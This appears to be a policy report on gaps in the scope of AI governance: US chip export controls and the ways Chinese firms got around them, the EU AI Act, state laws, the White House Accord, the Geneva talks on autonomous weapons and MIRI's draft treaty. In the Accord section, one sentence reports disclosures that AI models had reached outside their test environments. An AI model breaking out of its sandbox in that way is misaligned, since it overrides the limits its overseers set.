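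Israeli strikes on Lebanon continued during the ceasefire. Naharnet's *Israel strikes 'Radwan Force training camp' in West Bekaa* (2026) reports that in late November Israel bombed what it called a Hezbollah training camp in eastern Lebanon and said the rockets there were meant for use against Israelis. Lebanese media called further strikes on 30 November a breach of the ceasefire, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026). Israel can reply that Hezbollah has not disarmed. The framework makes each side's duty depend on what the other does first, so both complaints can be correct.

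### Promises about allies

In the June memorandum, the United States and Iran promised that their allies would stop fighting, which neither government could ensure alone. They did not promise to stop helping allies that kept fighting, although both could have kept that promise. When the deal was announced, Naharnet's *US-Iran deal leaves major Lebanon questions unresolved* (2026) pointed out that it apparently did nothing about Iran's support for Hezbollah. The published text confirms this, and it does not restrict American support for Israel either. The 1963 test ban avoided this mistake by barring its parties from encouraging or taking part in anyone else's tests.

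In an AI agreement between the United States and China, the ally left out might be a country with large data centres and no wish to limit its training runs. Neither power could promise that such a country would comply. The United States could promise to stop selling it advanced chips and cloud services. This would be costly, and American reluctance to put similar pressure on Israel suggests that a government may refuse to promise it. Ending sales would also do little about chips the country already had, just as cutting off Hezbollah's supplies would have left the group with its existing rockets.

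The parties to an AI agreement would also have good reasons for secrecy, because lists of data centres and chips are sensitive. But they could publish their obligations and keep the inventories confidential, as the United States and Russia did with much of the data they exchanged under New START. If their leaders instead described an unpublished understanding in separate statements, each government could tell its companies that training abroad was exempt, and no outsider could prove either wrong.

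## AI chip export controls: training abroad, subsidiaries and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have kept much of their access to computing power by buying redesigned chips, smuggling restricted ones and training models in other countries. These methods are the closest available evidence of how companies might get round an AI agreement based on compute.

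The comparison with treaties is limited because China never agreed to these controls. They are American rules aimed at a rival, so a Chinese company that gets around them does not break any promise its government made, and China has no duty to help enforce them. A violation is a breach of American law by an exporter, reseller or buyer, and a gap in scope defeats the American aim of keeping Chinese companies from training the most advanced models.

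### Performance, destination and user

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and defines their coverage in three ways.

- **Performance:** a chip needs a licence only above certain technical limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800.
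- **Destination:** the strictest rules apply to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.
- **End user:** some rules apply to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in one of those countries. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need a licence for American goods. It added 140 names in one day in December 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

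The controls also reach chips made abroad with American technology. Without that extension they would miss most Nvidia chips, which a Taiwanese company manufactures.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance measures, more destinations, and a headquarters test |
| December 2024 | Limits on advanced memory chips, and more names on the Entity List |
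| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights (BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026) |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule: listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries (BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027) |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of H200-class chips to China |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

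As of December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send an advanced chip to China, to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere, or to a foreign data centre that will rent a lot of computing power to Chinese customers. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, also need a licence unless the buyer is an American company.

The rules for exports to China itself have loosened. Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. BIS still presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site outside China.

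### Chips designed to fit the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. The connection limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 that calculated just as fast but connected at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

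Slower connections hamper large training runs, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to its December 2024 technical report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which measures performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 calculated at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but read from memory faster, which inference depends on heavily. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the government required a licence for them.

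All of these sales were lawful when Nvidia made them. The A800 and H800 were clear scope gaps, since the government changed the rule to stop them. The H20 is harder to classify because American policy towards it kept changing. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, relented that summer, and agreed by January 2026 to consider sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Licensed H200 sales are not a gap, since the government has decided to allow them.

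In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could do AI with it, she would control it the next day. The US did not control the H20 until 16 months later, under a new administration. A government that writes its own rules can at least try to act within a day, but treaty parties would have to agree on each new limit, and a party whose companies benefited from the old one could refuse.

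### Training abroad and renting chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could lawfully use them in someone else's data centre. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with 15 hard drives each. The drives held a total of 4.8 petabytes of training data, which the engineers used to train a model on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken months.

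The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had paid about $100 million for servers with some 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips, and that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, would use them. The chips went to an Indonesian buyer in Indonesia, and the Chinese user never owned them. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, describes a general shift among Chinese companies towards data centres in Southeast Asia.

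A customer can also use the chips without travelling. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an Amazon cloud account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips.

This was legal because BIS did not treat providing computing capacity through a cloud as an export. It issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS kept that position when it began restricting the chips in 2022, so offshore training and cloud rental fell outside the controls' scope for four years, provided the chips had reached the data centre lawfully and the work had no military purpose.

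The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who knows that a data centre will use advanced chips to supply "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China needs a licence to export or transfer those chips. BIS controls the chip's use rather than the rental, so it can act without declaring that renting is an export. A data centre's operator also needs a licence if the centre later starts serving such companies on that scale. Centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

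Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. If the servers in Malaysia each held the usual eight H100s, the engineers were using about 2,400 chips, three times the threshold. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 10^25 FLOP run, 760 chips perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days. A Chinese company can still do useful work at that scale, but it would need more than a year to match a 10^25 FLOP run.

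The rule leaves at least three other openings:

- BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, meaning sites that share work as one system. A company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators seems to stay below the threshold, although it would struggle to combine them in a single run.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, need no licence. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator could reclassify forbidden work as permitted work.
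- The licence requirement applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands or uses abroad. A Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States appears to fall outside it.

Congress has been working on the same problem. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. In June two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would help officials learn about such customers but would not ban them. John Moolenaar, who sponsored the bill and chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as an important step, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

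Malaysia and the other host countries have not promised to enforce any of these rules. BIS has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Those threats give a country that wants to host data centres a strong incentive to cooperate. The Allies had no comparable leverage over the Soviet Union when it hosted German weapons work in the 1920s.

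### Subsidiaries and the headquarters test

Chinese buyers could easily evade controls that applied only to companies in China by founding a company in Singapore. To prevent this, BIS has required a licence for AI chips since November 2023 whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer operates.

In May 2025, however, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had reorganised the existing licence requirements. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that exporters began to ask whether the headquarters test had lapsed with the rule. Some may have shipped Nvidia's best chips to Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia and Singapore without licences. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington with the claim that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Two days later,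 BIS stated in new guidance that the test had applied all along. Bloomberg reported that some administration officials privately disagreed.

BIS has the better legal argument. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026 and required licences for more buyers than the old rules, so a sale to a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence under either. On that reading, the unlicensed sales were violations. But the government had told exporters that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which makes any prosecution awkward. Liu cites trade lawyers who regard the guidance as a clarification. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the chip supply chain.

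The Entity List had a larger gap because a listing covered only the organisation it named. BIS listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025. For two years those subsidiaries could lawfully buy American goods that their parent could not, unless the goods needed a licence for other reasons.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 addressed purchases through unlisted subsidiaries by automatically extending each listing to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi Jinping, in which China put off new controls on rare earth exports. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The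 United States has knowingly reopened this gap in scope until then. The headquarters test for AI chips is a separate rule and still applies, so the suspension matters mainly for other goods, such as less powerful chips and parts for making chips.

The truce also means that China has had some say in these controls. It did not accept them, but it bargained over how far they would extend.

Neither rule covers a company outside China that has no Chinese parent, such as a Singapore company with Singaporean shareholders, even if all its customers and money come from China. Under the November rule, exporters and data centres should also look for indirect ownership and control, but a private exporter has limited means of identifying the real owners behind nominees.

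### Smuggling

Smuggling violates the export controls under any reading of them. A smuggler ships controlled chips to China without a licence, usually through a company in a third country that claims to be the final user, much as Khan's middlemen moved centrifuge parts through Dubai.

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that July that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

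Prosecutions show that the larger figures are at least possible. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Others in the scheme had put a fictitious brand name on the chips. In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC. If the charges are proved, and a server with eight chips costs roughly $300,000, that one case would involve about 67,000 chips. Prosecutors said the defendants had set up dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to inspect.

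In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this the first such admission. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek.

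Both of Huang's statements can be true. Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, and a sale to an approved buyer is lawful even if that buyer's customer later sends the servers to China, unless Nvidia knew or should have known. Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the committee, said that one of the main questions was why the government had let Nvidia endanger national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

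Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. Nvidia has said that it found no sign of diversion. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers before November 2026, that was probably lawful, but moving any of them to China would have been illegal. The public evidence does not establish which happened.

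#### Checking where chips are

The main proposal against smuggling is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, which would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. With a server in Singapore, a chip in southern Malaysia could pass that test, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not.

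The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster the company could track its chips. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three security companies have endorsed the bill, but all three develop location technology and would profit from it.

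The bill may not require location signals. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, and allows a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice. The alleged dummy servers support that objection. Negotiators are considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expects in December 2026.

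Location checks would help against smuggling but not against rental, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet is still at the location listed in its export papers.

### Distillation

A company can also gain some of the benefit of restricted chips without using any. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This lets the developer benefit from computation that the stronger model's owner has already paid for.

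On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

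Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, falls outside the chip controls because they cover hardware and its use. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some model weights, but not answers, and BIS has now rescinded that part too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use their models to build competitors, so distillation for that purpose breaks a contract. Opening accounts under false names may also break the law.

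People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials said when they defended it in talks in July, and American companies also use it, mostly on their own models.

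The second view is more plausible, because a developer needs a capable model of its own before distillation can improve it much, and building one takes chips and skilled engineers. The American official also has a reason to prefer the first view, since it implies that the chip controls would otherwise have worked. The Chinese developers' acquaintances have the opposite incentive, and none of the three people is named.

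Unlike using smuggled chips, distillation requires continued access to the stronger model, so American companies can restrict it by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious accounts. They cannot do this for models whose weights anyone can download.

Distillation would use very little of the compute allowed under a limit on training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. One training pass through this text would therefore take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^25 run.

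## AI rules in force and under negotiation: where their coverage stops

The American chip controls restrict hardware, but governments have also begun to regulate AI models and their uses. Some of these rules apply when a developer trains a model, others when it puts one on the market or when somebody uses one. Most of the rules in force require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents, and none caps the size of a training run.

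### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Article 2 covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign ones "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A bank in Paris therefore cannot avoid the rules by paying a firm in Singapore to run its credit-scoring system and send back the results. A 2026 amendment did not change these clauses.

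The EU's AI rules deal with relocation much better than the Versailles bans on making weapons "in Germany" did, because a developer that wants European customers cannot escape the rules by moving its offices or data centres abroad.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company could train a very capable model in Frankfurt, use it only for its own research, and have almost no obligations under the Act.

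The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, so a developer cannot count on avoiding these duties by staying just under it, as Nvidia did with US export limits when it designed the H20 chip.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors. The exemption depends on how a system is marketed or used, "with or without modification", rather than on what it was designed for. An army's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan operations is therefore exempt. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering systems "exclusively designed"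 for those purposes.

The EU had limited room to cover military AI in its AI Act, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the Act adds that public international law is the better framework for military AI. Under that framework, countries are discussing weapons that choose their own targets at talks in Geneva, which have not produced binding rules.

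### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

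The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf" (Article 3). For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change the declaration at any time. This was a compromise with the United States, which had pressed for a treaty limited to the public sector.

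Two parties can therefore both comply fully even if one regulates its AI companies strictly and the other relies on laws it already had. A company that wants lighter rules may find them in another country that is party to the convention.

Under the article, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, so it may choose whether to. The article excludes matters of national defence from the convention altogether.

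### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases developers' obligations on training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's and roughly equals the compute of 100,000 H100s running for a month. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework.

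The California test applies from the start of training, so it covers models that the EU Act misses. When large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using models internally, before customers have access, they must also send a summary to the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

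The revenue test exempts small firms from the paperwork, but also well-funded laboratories that sell little. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would require a report on release but no safety framework.

Distillation weakens the compute test, because a developer counts only the operations used to train its own model, not those used to train the stronger model it was distilled from. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. Later amendments reworked the bill's definitions.

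The same bill applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This wording is broad, since almost any popular model operates partly in New York. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no office or assets in the country.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

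- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. It creates no legal duty. In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

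| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a first compliance review by the board committee |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies will "aim to" have the committee meet. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no findings for a year, and still have met every deadline.

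The Accord covers only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models and rent out computing power on a vast scale, did not sign, and neither did any developer based outside the United States.

Mahmood (2026) objects in a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons or AI agents that could start cyberattacks, and that nothing in it legally compels the companies. He is right about weapons and legal force but only half right about agents, because the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. That promise followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached outside their test environments. The promise does not cover agents that customers deliberately use for attacks, though the controls on cyber risk may prevent some of these.

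The omission of weapons matters less than it seems, because six companies cannot make rules for armies. They could, however, have promised not to sell models for certain military uses, and did not.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. For more than ten years, its parties have discussed weapons that select their own targets. On 4 September 2026 an expert group adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

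#### The working definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) covers an argument over whether adding "identify" narrowed the definition.

The key words in the final version of the definition are "is capable of". In den Bosch explained, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that neither the purpose of a system's design nor its primary function matters. The group had considered tests based on purpose or primary function and did not adopt them, whereas the blinding laser protocol relies on a purpose test. Under the capability test, adding a button for human approval does not take a drone out of the definition if the drone can also attack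 when nobody presses it. Software updates are harder to deal with, because a drone that needs a pilot today may not need one after an update, and an inspector who examined it before the update would have found nothing.

The definition also excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets". According to the chair, this means a group that the soldiers planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to hit, the definition still covers the weapon. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders could rarely check it because it depends on what the soldiers knew when they launched.

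The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the elements as a basis for negotiation, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the August draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft had also lost an earlier clause limiting these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC also fears that police forces would acquire such weapons, which a treaty about armed conflict would do little to prevent. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced further deletions at the last minute.

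#### The review conference and the states outside

The parties met in November to decide what to do with the elements, but the convention works by consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

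Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts about half the world's governments as supporters of a treaty, although Jurist describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The convention has 128 parties, which leaves out more than 60 members of the United Nations, including Iran and North Korea. Parties choose which protocols to accept, so a new protocol would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it. Since they could have stayed out, they probably blocked negotiations to avoid the pressure that a widely accepted treaty would put on their armed forces and on the allies who fight alongside them.

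Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after the CCW talks had disappointed them. They got strong bans quickly, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty made this way would probably also lack the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

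### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint text. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which appears to be the firmest result so far. The affirmation covers only that decision and has no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that about a third of the governments present accepted.

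The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Officials had argued about distillation in July. The three-way talks reported before the Shenzhen summit in November concerned AI in nuclear arsenals. Even a firm promise on that subject would not cover training, computing power or other uses of AI.

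According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to delay negotiations until the United States has a larger lead in AI. They put the lead at six to twelve months and want to extend it to as much as two years, so that China would rather accept a deal soon than a worse one later. Mahmood doubts that unequal powers can reach such a deal. He argues that past treaties on strategic arms came about either because the two sides were at parity or because one side concluded that it could not win.

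His rule is hard to test because the second condition could explain almost any unequal treaty after the fact. The Soviet Union, for example, gave up far more tanks than NATO under the CFE Treaty, and one can always say it had already lost the competition. The plan to wait has a more practical weakness, because a two-year lead would give China more reason both to sign and to catch up in secret afterward.

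### One model, followed through the rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a country that has no AI law and has joined none of these agreements. The company has $200 million in yearly revenue and no office in Europe or the United States. It publishes the model's weights. A company in Paris uses the model to screen job applicants, and an army uses it to pick targets for drones.

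| Step | Rules that apply | Rules that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Training | American chip controls, if the chips or their owner required a licence | EU AI Act, since the model is not yet on the market. The Accord, since the developer did not sign |
| Release of the weights | EU AI Act. On paper, California's duty to publish a report | The state laws' duties for large developers, since revenue is too low |
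| Use in Paris | EU AI Act | The Accord |
| Use by an army | The laws of war | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention, the Accord |

The EU first gains authority over a developer when the developer releases its model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as placing it on the market. The developer would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. The EU can fine a developer that ignores its obligations, but a company with no European assets may not pay. The Commission can also order the model's withdrawal, but this achieves little once thousands of people have copies.

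The developer could try to stay outside the Act by excluding Europeans in its licence, as Meta did in 2025 with some of its Llama 4 models. Under the guidelines, a firm that then built the model into a product and sold it in the EU would count as the model's provider. That firm would take on duties it could hardly carry out, such as documenting how somebody else had trained the model.

The Paris company's position is simpler. It is established in the EU and uses an AI system for recruitment, which the Act classes as high-risk, so it must arrange human oversight and keep records. However, the 2026 amendment postponed most such duties until December 2027 or later. Fine-tuning the model on its own data would not make the company responsible for the model itself unless the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training computation. That is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP here, far more than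 a recruiter would use.

If the army is French, the Act's military exemption applies, and it would also cover a Paris contractor that adapted the model solely for that army. France would still have to review the weapon's legality under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey and the United States have not joined that protocol, although American policy requires similar reviews. If the drones can find and attack targets without further human action, they fit the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon. Meeting the definition has no legal consequence because the group's elements are not binding. Turkey stated for the record in September that it does not regard them as creating new obligations.

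## A draft treaty against superintelligence, clause by clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would cap training runs. No rule now in force does this. MIRI published the text in November 2025, and a conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), followed in July. No government has taken up the treaty, and MIRI accepts that the political will does not exist yet. It offers the draft as an example of what a working ban would need, with notes on the older agreements behind each clause.

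The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI thinks that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. Many AI researchers put the risk much lower, but MIRI's belief explains the scope it chose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs, but a treaty against superintelligence would fail as soon as anyone built one. Any place or activity the draft leaves out is therefore a potential scope gap.

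The United States and China would found the agreement, and other states could join later. The founders would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and oversees a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would coordinate inspections and keep the register of chips. Negotiators could add members to the Council, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) acknowledges that it may only ever consist of the two founders.

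### The limits and the arithmetic behind them

The draft sets limits on training runs and on clusters of chips:

| What someone wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Train with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of all code and data, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Train with more than 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
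| Train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |
| Keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Legal only at a declared, monitored site, with 120 days to get it there |

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have violated it, and the drafters count 50 to 100 models above this threshold by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the draft lets people keep using them and restricts only further training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low limits by the uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous AI would need. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before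 training it.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. The drafters assume 8-bit numbers and half the top speed, which comes back to 9.9 × 10^14. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

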